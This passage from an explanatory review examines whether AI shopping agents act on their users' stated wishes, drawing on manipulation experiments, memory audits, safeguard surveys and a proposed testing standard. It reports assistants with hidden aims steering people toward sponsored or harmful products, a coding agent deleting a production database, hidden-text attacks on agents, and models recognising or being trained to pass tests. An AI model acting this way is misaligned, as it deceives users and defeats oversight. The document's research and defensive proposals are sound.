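| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chat with the model told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Choosing at random would have produced 20%, so moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. Instructing the models to persuade users had a large effect, and all five models were about equally persuasive. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

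The models rarely lied outright. They described sponsored books enthusiastically, at greater length, and in terms tailored to the reader. They added caveats to the other books or described them in one flat sentence, and these two tactics were the most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. However, the models chose when to use each tactic, so the association doesn't prove which ones worked.

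Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had been persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which suggests that they were interested in the books and had not just agreed reluctantly. But choosing a free e-book carries little risk, and someone persuaded to take out the wrong mortgage may regret it.

### Assistants that steer people toward harmful choices

A randomly sponsored book may still suit its reader. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could lead people to something worse. They gave 233 people a fictional user's request, such as a fitness tracker within a certain budget, and four options to rate. One option suited the request. The other three were harmful: one was probably a scam, one cost too much, and one had a low initial price but an expensive subscription. Other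 participants rated responses to emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend.

Each person then discussed the options with GPT-4o and rated them again. For some people, GPT-4o had instructions to be neutral and helpful. For others, it had a hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options, and in some of these cases it also had a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
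|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised harmful switches in purchases by 33.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant, which would make the increase 26.5 points. The effect is large either way. The list of tactics did not increase harmful switches further, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to build such an assistant.

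Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The study's main weakness is that the needs belonged to an imaginary user and nobody spent any money. It shows that an assistant can make people misjudge which product fits a request, but people may be harder to manipulate when their own wishes and money are at stake.

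*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. The model had a hidden aim of moving them in a particular direction. Its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in another.

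In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. But the two conditions changed people's minds and behavior about equally often. Talking to the model changed opinions on policy more than reading the cards did. It was especially effective for investments, where people were also more likely to stake a bonus on the strategy they had chosen. The results for health were weaker and mixed.

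More manipulation therefore didn't reliably mean more influence, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The cards also argued for one side, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to reading one-sided material, not the effect of manipulation compared with neutral information.

### How researchers decide that a preference was manipulated

Each of these experiments used one or more of five criteria. Sabour and colleagues compared people's ratings with an earlier baseline, used a control group and gave the assistant a hidden incentive. Salvi and colleagues also used a control group and a hidden incentive, and checked whether people later felt regret. Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulative tactics in the model's replies and measured changes of mind separately, because honest arguments can also change minds. The experiments on agents relied on control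 conditions, such as pages without dark patterns.

An investigator with a single complaint has less to work with than these researchers did.

| Criterion | What it shows | What it leaves open | Could it be applied to one real purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | The preference changed | Why it changed | Yes, if someone recorded the preference before the sales pitch |
| Control group | The pitch changed some people's choices | Whether it changed this person's choice | Only for the agent, by running it again |
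| Hidden incentive | Someone had a motive | Whether they acted on it or succeeded | Yes, with access to the agent's instructions and commissions |
| Manipulative tactics | Someone tried to manipulate | Whether it worked | Yes, if the page and conversation survive |
| Later regret | The user objects now | Whether the pitch caused the choice | Yes, but it misses many cases |

A change from the baseline is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the purchase scenarios that Sabour and colleagues used, people often switched to a harmful option even after talking to the neutral assistant. A harmful switch was only

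61.4 / 28.3 = 2.2

times as likely with the hidden aim. An investigator who started with even odds that the assistant was manipulative would be about 68% sure after seeing one such switch.

A control group, as noted earlier, can't settle an individual case. In the e-book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book in a chat without persuasion. If persuasion put nobody off these books, about

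26.8 / 61.2 = 44%

of the sponsored choices in the persuasive chat would have happened anyway. A company that persuaded a million customers this way would clearly have changed many of their choices, yet it could plausibly deny responsibility for any particular one.

Regret, by contrast, can undercount manipulation, because people may not regret a manipulated choice. About a third of participants kept their book at first, and that share fell by five percentage points after they learned about the persuasion, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book gave it up. Regret can also depend on how people learn the truth, and a user may feel none because they never received a full explanation. The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout, which suggests that they were reacting to the researchers' fuller explanation.

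If the complaint is that a page manipulated the agent, an investigator can run an intervention test on the saved page, with and without the false notice. If the agent buys the final-sale shoes in 80 of 100 runs with the notice and in 5 of 100 without it, the notice almost certainly influenced the original purchase. The test requires the same version of the model, the same user data and an accurate copy of the page.

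The page the agent saw may be the hardest of these to get. de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that an agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms it saw when it made a purchase. Using software that identified itself as automated, they assessed 330 online stores and could determine the full price of a purchase at only 18. A merchant's signed order helps prove what the agent bought, but it doesn't record what else was on the page, such as a countdown clock.

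The most practical way to show that a user was manipulated is to combine evidence. Suppose the user asked for returnable shoes before seeing any products, the saved page contains a false notice, the seller profited from it, and the user dropped that condition immediately afterwards. Together these facts make a strong case for manipulation, though none would be enough alone.

### Persuasion and manipulation in the shoe shop

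Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. If the user who wanted returnable shoes decides to buy the $85 final-sale pair instead of the $110 mesh pair, whether they were manipulated depends on what they were told first.

| What the user was told | Accurate? | Who had an interest? | Judgment |
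|---|---|---|---|
| The final-sale pair saves $25, but you can't return it | Yes | The seller | Persuasion |
| Only one pair is left, when there are forty | No | The seller | Manipulation |
| Only one pair is left, and this is true | Yes | The seller | Usually persuasion |
| A glowing paragraph about the final-sale pair and a flat sentence about the mesh pair, from an agent with a secret commission | Yes | The agent's provider | Manipulation |
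| The same descriptions, from an agent with no commission | Yes | Nobody | Poor advice |

A false notice that shoes are about to sell out is easy to condemn. A true one is usually fair, since users can take the low stock into account, but it is harder to defend if the seller releases one pair at a time to keep the notice true.

The unequal descriptions are the hardest to judge because every sentence could be accurate, and the e-book experiment suggests they may be among the most effective. The list of eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues used includes false urgency but has no category for describing one product more warmly than another. A user who learned about the commission and its effect on the descriptions would probably object, so the unequal descriptions count as manipulation under the definition used here. A "Sponsored" label alone doesn't change that, because it discloses the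 commission but not how it affected the advice.

An auditor can test for this without knowing what the user wanted, by running the agent again with the commission on the mesh pair. If the mesh pair now gets the glowing paragraph, the commission determined the advice. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, which allowed a similar comparison. When instructed to persuade, their models wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. Without those instructions, the descriptions showed almost no difference. The test works best on the agent's first recommendation, because the user's later replies would depend on what the agent had said.

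Providers could also forbid some promotions. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) proposes that no commercial benefit should make up for a product's failure to meet a shopper's firm requirement. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't promote the final-sale pair to someone who had asked for returnable shoes. But it could get around the rule by first talking the user out of wanting returns, so the provider should apply the rule to what the user asked for before any promotion began. The user could still drop the requirement, but the agent couldn't earn a commission by suggesting it.

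## Evidence from agents and assistants in use

Experiments can show that an agent is capable of ignoring or misreading its user, but not which safeguards companies have built into their products, what those products have recorded about people, or how much people let them do. To learn these things, researchers depend on public documentation, data that users request from providers, surveys and the companies' own figures.

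### Safeguards in 21 production systems

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined how 21 widely used systems controlled their agents as of April. The systems included coding agents such as Claude Code, computer-use agents such as Manus, and business platforms such as Amazon Bedrock.

The researchers worked from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. Two of them separately labeled the safeguards in a random fifth of the material and agreed on a scheme. One then labeled the rest, and the other spot-checked the labels. The scheme has five categories, and a system counts toward a category if it has at least one safeguard of that kind.

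| Safeguard | How it works | Systems that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Someone sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent pauses, and the user allows or refuses an action | 15 |
| Policies | Someone writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labels | Someone marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do with them | 0 |
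| Intent anchoring | Software compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 0 |

According to the paper, every system relied on scope limits, approvals or policies. The count for policies may be too high, because the paper's detailed table lists 14 sets of policies but only 11 systems, with Claude Code appearing three times and Cursor twice.

Intent anchoring is the only category in which software compares what the agent does with what the user asked for. Without it, an agent confined to one folder can still delete the wrong file there, and only the user can notice. The term refers to checks against an ordinary prompt, not a signed mandate, and the study doesn't cover payment protocols such as AP2.

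Wang and colleagues argue that companies have learned from experience to trust human decisions over a model's judgment of what the user intended. They raise two other explanations, both untested. Users may not value a check they never see, and they may resent an agent that refuses a request for no obvious reason. Public documents are also more likely to omit a background check than an approval button. At least one company has built something close to intent anchoring, since the Databricks system described earlier compares an agent's actions with a declared purpose.

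The study suggests that declarations in plain language get the weakest enforcement. Claude Code and Cursor let users write standing rules in ordinary English, but the model that carries out the task also interprets the rules. Developers and administrators more often write rules enforced by separate, deterministic software. A user who writes "never change the production database" has declared a clear preference but depends entirely on the model to obey it.

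Approvals are better evidence of what a user agreed to, although the record is often thin. Many systems have an "always allow" button, so one click can authorize the same action indefinitely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for approval 84% less often when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. A session with 50 requests would then have only

50 × (1 − 0.84) = 8.

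This saves the user 42 interruptions, but it leaves an investigator with 8 decisions to examine instead of 50.

### What assistants have stored about their users

ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, called memories, for use in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 memories from 80 regular users, who had requested their records under European privacy law and donated them. Only 84 memories (4%) followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines health information in ChatGPT's records, gives a similar figure of over 95%.

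The 96% figure can include declared preferences as well as inferred ones. If a user mentions preferring work-life balance and ChatGPT saves it, the user has declared that preference without asking ChatGPT to save it. The researchers also detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased differently.

To find out how many memories went beyond what users had said, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each one with the user's history.

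| Relation to the user's history | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The 2,050 memories belonged to 65 of the participants, an average of about 32 each. At these rates, about

0.23 × 32 ≈ 7

of a typical user's memories would go beyond what that user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for someone else's party.

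Some of the 23% may be false alarms, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. GPT-4o may also have missed some cases, because the history included earlier memories, and a guess that ChatGPT had already saved could count as support for a new one. The earlier memories probably made little difference, since the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

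Many of these notes could influence a purchase. About half of them described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a preference, wish or goal, which is

0.52 × 0.73 = 38%

of all the memories.

Users can review, edit and delete their memories, but the saved sentences that Dash and colleagues quote don't show whether the user said something or the system guessed it. "User likes Nirvana" reads like something the user said, unless the product adds a label on screen. In laboratory tests of two other agents, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that 86% to 100% of the saved suggestions that users had never acknowledged were recorded in memory as confirmed information.

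The list of memories that an assistant shows its user may also be incomplete. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July. They chatted with each assistant as two invented people with unusual personal details that a model couldn't guess, then questioned it to see what it had kept. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored. Some of the gap may come from assistants searching old conversations rather than from a hidden profile, but in either case an agent could act on information missing from the list.

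Deletion was also unreliable, as all five assistants still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything. This is a problem for auditors as well as for users who want to correct a profile. An outside auditor might test whether a live agent depends on the note "likes leather" by deleting it and repeating the request. If the agent still buys leather, the note may have made no difference, or the deletion may have failed.

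An auditor would also want to know when each note appeared. A note saying "likes leather" might explain why the agent bought the boots if it was there before the purchase, but if it appeared afterwards, it may have been added because of the purchase. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, points out that users who can see a memory store see only its current contents, not what the system discarded or whether later events reinforced an entry.

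### What people say they would delegate

Shimizu and colleagues took their figures on delegation from a trade article about a survey of 25,590 people. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results. Accenture, a consulting firm that advises companies on selling through AI agents, ran the survey online in 16 countries in January.

| What the agent would do | Who makes the final decision | People willing |
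|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specific instruction, such as returning some shoes | The user | 74% |
| Choose a product within set limits | The user, who approves the payment | 32% |
| Choose and pay within set limits | The agent | 9% |

The tasks behind the 74% figure include resolving complaints and renewing subscriptions, so it is weaker support for shopping agents than it may seem. Willingness to let an agent buy autonomously was highest, at 12.5%, for recurring services such as insurance and utilities.

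Confusingly, 74% is also the share of people in the report who would rather rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This is compatible with the 9% figure, since someone can prefer the agent's judgment to a friend's and still want to approve the payment.

PYMNTS reports that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, and 37% would let them authorize payments. That 37% is about four times Accenture's figure for autonomous buying, but authorizing a payment could mean paying for something the user has already chosen. In both surveys, people were more reluctant to delegate payment decisions, but neither survey gives a reliable estimate of how many would let an agent buy unsupervised.

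### How people use live shopping agents

In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July with more than 30 card issuers and merchants. Birch also cites Meta's third-quarter earnings call, where Meta said that 10 million people in the US, roughly 3% of the population, had downloaded Muse in 40 days. Meta also said that shopping was the most common use so far and that purchases averaged over $200.

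The average is surprising, because 31% of people in the Accenture survey said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. But a few expensive orders can raise an average considerably. Nine purchases of $20 and one of $1,900 average

(9 × 20 + 1,900) / 10 = $208.

Early users of Muse are also likely to be more willing to delegate than people in general.

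Meta's figures don't conflict with the 9% in the survey, because they don't show how many people bought anything or whether Muse paid without asking. If users approved every order on a final screen, Muse's success would be evidence that people like having an agent choose for them, which 32% already said they would accept. The number of orders Muse completed without approval and the share that users returned would be much more informative.

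Shimizu and colleagues say that checkout features built into AI platforms have so far seen limited uptake, citing an article about OpenAI's retreat from its own. Popularity would be weak evidence of alignment anyway, because people might use an agent for convenience even if it often follows their order history instead of their instructions.

### When a user denies authorizing an action

If a user says an agent bought something they never asked for, someone has to establish what the user did authorize. Banks are poorly placed to do this. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), which reports on a banking conference in November.

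Card networks are registering agents so that merchants can recognize them. Registration alone doesn't establish whom an agent acts for or whether that person told it to place the order, and Birch points out that a merchant needs to know both.

AP2's records could help because, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), when someone disputes a transaction, they can show what information each participant received. The headline also says Google is "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. The records themselves would be some help if the purchase fell outside the mandate, such as a silver sneaker when the user signed for a gold one, but not if it met the mandate and still didn't satisfy the user.

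It is unclear whether any bank or court has publicly settled a dispute of this kind. In one documented incident from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit exceeded its user's wishes by deleting a production database, which holds the live data that a business runs on. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to overly broad settings that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

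The settings explain how the deletion was possible, but not whether the user wanted it. The agent had technical permission, so a check of its access rights would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a user who clicked "always allow" in March might honestly deny authorizing an action in October, even though the log would show that they had approved it. The explanation of the Replit incident also relies on the blog of the company whose product failed.

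Most of the evidence from real use depends on providers in this way, because outsiders see only what each company chooses or has to release. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memories because users had a legal right to their data and the export included those memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found no comparable memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini.

Complaints come from users rather than providers, but they can be misleading as a measure of harm. The number of complaints is roughly

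purchases × share that go wrong × share of those users who notice × share of those who complain.

Suppose two agents each make a million purchases, and one in ten users who notice a problem complains. The first agent is careless. It gets 1% of purchases wrong, and half of those users notice, which produces

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500 complaints.

The second agent steers 3% of its users to products that pay its provider a commission. In the shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 13% of people whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. If the same share of this agent's users notice, the result is

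1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.13 × 0.1 = 390 complaints.

The manipulative agent does three times as much damage and receives fewer complaints. Returns would be a better measure than complaints, because a user can send shoes back without suspecting wrongdoing. But users who have come to like the shoes will keep them, and the final-sale pair can't be returned.

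## What a standard for showing that an agent follows its user would have to require

The company that provides an agent controls most of the evidence about why the agent acted, and it has the most to lose from a bad finding. A standard would therefore have to specify what evidence the provider must produce for each of the five claims, and require someone else to check it.

| Claim | Requirement | Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it |
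|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every stored preference has a source and a date, and the agent never logs in as the user | Labels, the user's original words, and signatures from a key the provider does not hold | The provider and the user's device | Payment companies check signatures, and an auditor compares a sample of labels with the original conversations |
| Translation | The user reads a plain-language version of the record before it takes effect | Trials in which volunteers try to spot deliberately wrong versions | The provider | An independent tester |
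| Compliance | Software outside the agent checks every constraint at the moment of action | Signed receipts and refusals | The merchant, payment company or other service | Whoever would bear the loss, and later anyone resolving a dispute |
| Dependence | The action changes when the declaration changes, and stays the same when only the history does | Intervention tests on the version the provider will release | An independent laboratory, using a copy from the provider | A certification body |
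| Freedom from manipulation | The provider discloses every payment that could affect a recommendation, and records what the user wants before showing any seller's material | Payment lists, saved pages, and tests that move the commission to another product | The provider and the sellers | An auditor and the consumer regulator |

Compliance is the only one of these claims that companies already have a commercial reason to check. For the others, a standard has to provide for both the evidence and someone to check it.

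### Labeling each stored preference

A label should give the source of a preference, its date, and the words or behavior behind it. Both notes in this table concern leather, but they justify different actions.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | No leather | Likes leather |
| Source | The user's message: "Nothing made of leather, please" | Inferred from 12 orders |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | 14 June 2025 |
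| Applies to | The user's own shoes and clothes | Shoes |
| Approved by the user | Yes | No |
| What the agent may do with it | Rule products out | Sort products the user has not ruled out |

Ordinary software should record the source of a note when it saves the note. A language model that filled in the source later would have to guess, and some memory systems already record an agent's own suggestions as the user's preferences. When a system merges two notes, it should label the result with the weaker of the two sources. For example, if the user said "no leather" and the agent guessed that the reason was animal welfare, a merged note that reads "avoids animal products" is an inference. Until the user confirms it, that note should not stop the agent from buying wool socks.

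Labels also lose their value if the agent can pose as the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard for a merchant to tell the agent from the person. If an agent logged in as the user changed a setting, the change would look like the user's declaration. NIST recommends giving each agent its own credentials, linked to the user's identity, but adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

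### When an inference needs the user's approval

A standard should require an agent to get the user's approval before it relies on an inferred preference to take an action it would otherwise have to ask about. For example, an agent may reasonably guess that a user would accept store credit and use that guess to sort search results, but it should not rely on the guess to buy shoes that the shop will exchange only for store credit. Once the user approves an inferred preference, it becomes a declaration with a new date.

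But people who get too many requests stop reading them, as South and colleagues warned. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make the requests stop.

The number of requests depends heavily on what triggers them. Suppose an agent makes 30 purchases a month and uses four inferences in each. Asking about every inference would take

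30 × 4 = 120

approvals. If only one purchase in 20 relies on an inference for its authority, the agent has to ask once or twice a month. NIST also points to "flight plans", in which the user approves the outline of a whole task in advance.

A standard should also require providers to test whether users' approvals reflect what they want. Providers should occasionally send volunteers approval requests that conflict with their own instructions, and publish how many requests the volunteers refuse. If most volunteers approve these requests, a certifier should treat the product's approvals as weak evidence. This would also discourage providers from adding approval screens just to shift blame to the user.

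### Testing the agent before release

Each test of whether an agent's choice depends on the user's stated preference should use two runs with opposite preferences. For example, the tester could ask for no leather in one run and for leather in the other. The agent should pass only if it gets both right, so an agent that chooses mesh regardless of the request would fail.

Further pairs should keep the declaration and change the order history, or keep the product facts and change the seller's persuasion. In these pairs the purchase should stay the same. A standard that required 299 pairs of each of the three kinds would need

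3 × 299 × 2 = 1,794

runs, which software can do cheaply.

The laboratory needs more access than an ordinary customer has. It must be able to set the declaration, the history and the web page separately, clear the agent's memory, and confirm that the memory is empty. The provider should also give the laboratory the exact version of the agent it plans to sell, including the hidden instructions on how to treat sponsored products.

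### What 299 tests without a failure would prove

Suppose a standard requires violations in fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence. If an agent's true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The laboratory wants this chance to be at most 5% for any agent with a rate of 1% or more. The hardest such agent to catch has a rate of exactly 1%, so

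0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The agent would have to pass at least 299 trials without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that an agent that passed is good, which also depends on how many bad agents providers submit.

The number of tests grows as the limit gets stricter.

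| Violation rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One percent is not very strict for an agent in constant use. A user whose agent makes 100 purchases a year at that rate has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of at least one violation. That may be tolerable for shoes that the user can send back. For deleting files or sharing medical records, 0.1% would be a more sensible limit, and the laboratory would need ten times as many tests.

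Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good agents. An agent that violates its user's preferences in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, would pass 299 tests in a row only 22% of the time. A laboratory can reject fewer good agents by running more tests and allowing a failure or two, without making it easier for an agent with a 1% violation rate to pass.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% rate passes |
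|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A provider could also keep repeating the evaluation until its agent passes by chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 fresh attempts. Laboratories should register each attempt before it starts and publish every result, including failures.

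These figures apply only when the tests are a random sample of the cases the standard covers. Many technical tests have a different purpose. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) presents software that helps merchants decide whether an agent's order may go ahead. The software passed all 66 of its tests, but Sfiris chose them to check particular functions and says that they don't establish an error rate for any population. Even 66 random purchases without a violation would have ruled out only violation rates above 4.4%.

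Independence is just as important as the number of tests. Suppose the 299 cases come from 30 shops, about ten from each, and the agent tends to succeed or fail on a whole shop at once. Survey researchers adjust for such clusters by dividing the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With ρ = 0.3, the 299 tests are worth about

299 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81

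independent ones, and 81 tests without a failure rule out only rates above 3.6%.

### New tasks, new versions and attackers who adapt

A pass also doesn't carry over to a different mix of tasks. Suppose an agent violates its user's preferences in 0.2% of clothing orders and 5% of travel bookings. If 90% of the test cases are clothing orders, its overall rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

which is within the limit. For a user who splits purchases equally between clothes and travel, the rate is 2.6%. A certificate should therefore list the kinds of task it covers, with a separate result for each. An agent that fails every gift order could still have a good average if gifts are rare.

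An update creates a new agent for the purposes of the test. One update described earlier reversed a model's preference for where products appeared on the page, without anyone asking for that change. A provider that released a new version each month would have to run

12 × 299 = 3,588

tests a year for each kind of task, which is feasible if software runs them. Rerunning the old cases is useful for spotting sudden changes, but it can't replace new cases, because the developers may have adjusted the update until it passed the old ones. Changes to the hidden instructions or the memory system should trigger a new test too, even if the model stays the same.

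Attackers cause a deeper problem, because they don't choose web pages at random. Suppose hidden text succeeds against an agent 1% of the time, and an attacker tries 299 different versions. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 95%.

By the same arithmetic that made the laboratory confident in its result, the attacker can be confident of success. The attacker can then put the winning version on every page, and the violation rate for that shop's customers could approach 100%. For attacks, a certificate should report how hard skilled people tried to mislead the agent and how well their best attempt worked, since an average over attempts is a poor guide to the one an attacker will use. NIST is working on a shared vocabulary for this kind of testing. NIST (2026) announced a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

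Providers can also train agents to pass the test. A model can learn the cases if they are public, and even secret cases may look artificial enough for a model to recognize as tests. Researchers have found internal signs that one model represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention this. Keeping the cases secret helps stop models from learning them, but only covert testing addresses the risk that a model will recognize a test. The laboratory would open ordinary accounts, build up realistic order histories and buy real products, as mystery shoppers do.

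Suppose an agent passes all 299 open tests but fails nine of 299 covert ones. If its true failure rate were the same in both, the chance that all nine failures would fall among the covert tests would be about 0.2%. That result would justify withdrawing the certificate, but the laboratory would still have to find out whether the agent had recognized the open tests or whether real shops were harder.

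### Disclosing payments from sellers

Users should learn about a payment when the agent makes a recommendation, and the disclosure should explain how the payment affected that recommendation. "The seller pays us $8 if you buy this pair, and we list it first for that reason" is much more informative than "Sponsored". But the e-book experiment suggests that even clear labels may protect users only a little, so disclosure to auditors may matter more.

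An auditor needs a list of what the provider would earn from each product the agent considered, including indirect benefits such as a higher margin on the provider's own brand or a fee for using a particular card. Without the list, the auditor doesn't know which commissions to change when testing whether they affect the advice.

According to the law firm Ashurst, a policy paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gives the example of a personal shopping and finance agent and lists hidden incentives among the dangers. The paper's safeguards include clear disclosure, mandatory confirmation, and a business that accepts liability for what the agent does.

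### Records that would settle a dispute

Kaushik writes that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates help answer these questions, but they don't help with complaints that the agent followed an old profile or that a false notice misled the user.

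To investigate those complaints, someone would need a fuller record containing:

- the user's original request, with its time
- the stored preferences that the agent used, with their labels
- the product pages and approval screens as they appeared
- the alternatives the agent considered and what the provider would have earned from each
- the version of the model and its hidden instructions.

The provider should also keep each retired version available to auditors until the period for disputes ends. Otherwise nobody can rerun the purchase with a different declaration, which gives the best evidence of whether the agent's choice depended on what the user declared.

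Such a record is a serious threat to privacy, because it shows what the user wanted, considered and nearly bought. One remedy is to store the full record on the user's device, encrypted, and give an independent timestamping service only its hash. If a dispute arises, the user can reveal the relevant parts, and the hash shows that nobody has changed them since. The hash doesn't show that the original record was complete, so auditors would still need to compare a sample of records with what agents did. Users without a backup could also lose their evidence if they lose their device.

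The amount of detail in the record should also depend on the stakes. A receipt, a mandate and a saved page are probably enough for an $85 pair of shoes. For a mortgage, the full record is worth the loss of privacy, and the lender already has to keep much of it.

Detailed records could be used against the user. A company might answer a complaint about leather boots by producing a mandate that the user signed a month earlier, before giving up leather. A standard should therefore treat a signed declaration only as evidence of what the user approved on that date. It should require that declarations have an expiry date, that new restrictions take effect immediately, and that canceling a permission be as easy as granting it. The company would then have to show that the declaration was still in force when the agent acted.

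Sfiris proposes something similar for the merchant's side of the transaction. In seven simulated purchases, the software allowed an order, and then something relevant changed, such as the price, the stock or the returns policy. The software blocked each order until it had made a fresh decision. When Sfiris disabled individual safeguards, the predicted failures appeared. A valid mandate is therefore only one of the conditions for going ahead with an order. The same kind of check could test whether the user has changed a preference since signing the mandate, if the software has access to the user's latest settings.

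### What current efforts cover

Work on standards for agents has advanced quickly in 2026, but nearly all of it concerns who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

| Effort | Stage in late 2026 | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, working from AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Specifications in development | Provenance and compliance for purchases | Why the agent chose a product |
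| EMVCo | Draft framework, comments closed in September | Compliance when a permission lasts over several card payments | How the user's wishes became a permission |
| NIST's agent identity project | Concept paper and two blog posts | Identity, delegation and logs in organizations | Agents that individuals use |
| CMA | Guidance on existing law | Accurate results, disclosure and monitoring | No test method or pass mark |

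Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, names three "non-negotiable requirements" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Every agent needs an identity that others can verify, every transaction needs limits set by a person, and every action must be traceable to someone who can withdraw the agent's authority. An agent buying shoes could meet all three requirements and still choose the permitted pair that pays the highest commission over the pair that best fits the user's preferences.

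NIST's project is broader in that it also considers where an agent's inputs come from. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the origin of users' prompts and of the data an agent reads, which would help distinguish a user's declaration from text planted by a seller. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to log both actions and intent in a form nobody can alter. However, the intent recorded in such a log would still be only the agent's own account.

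Their paper covers agents inside organizations and leaves agents for individuals to possible later work. It was a request for comments, and the comment period closed in April. The project's second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October, so a finished guide for consumer agents probably won't be available soon.

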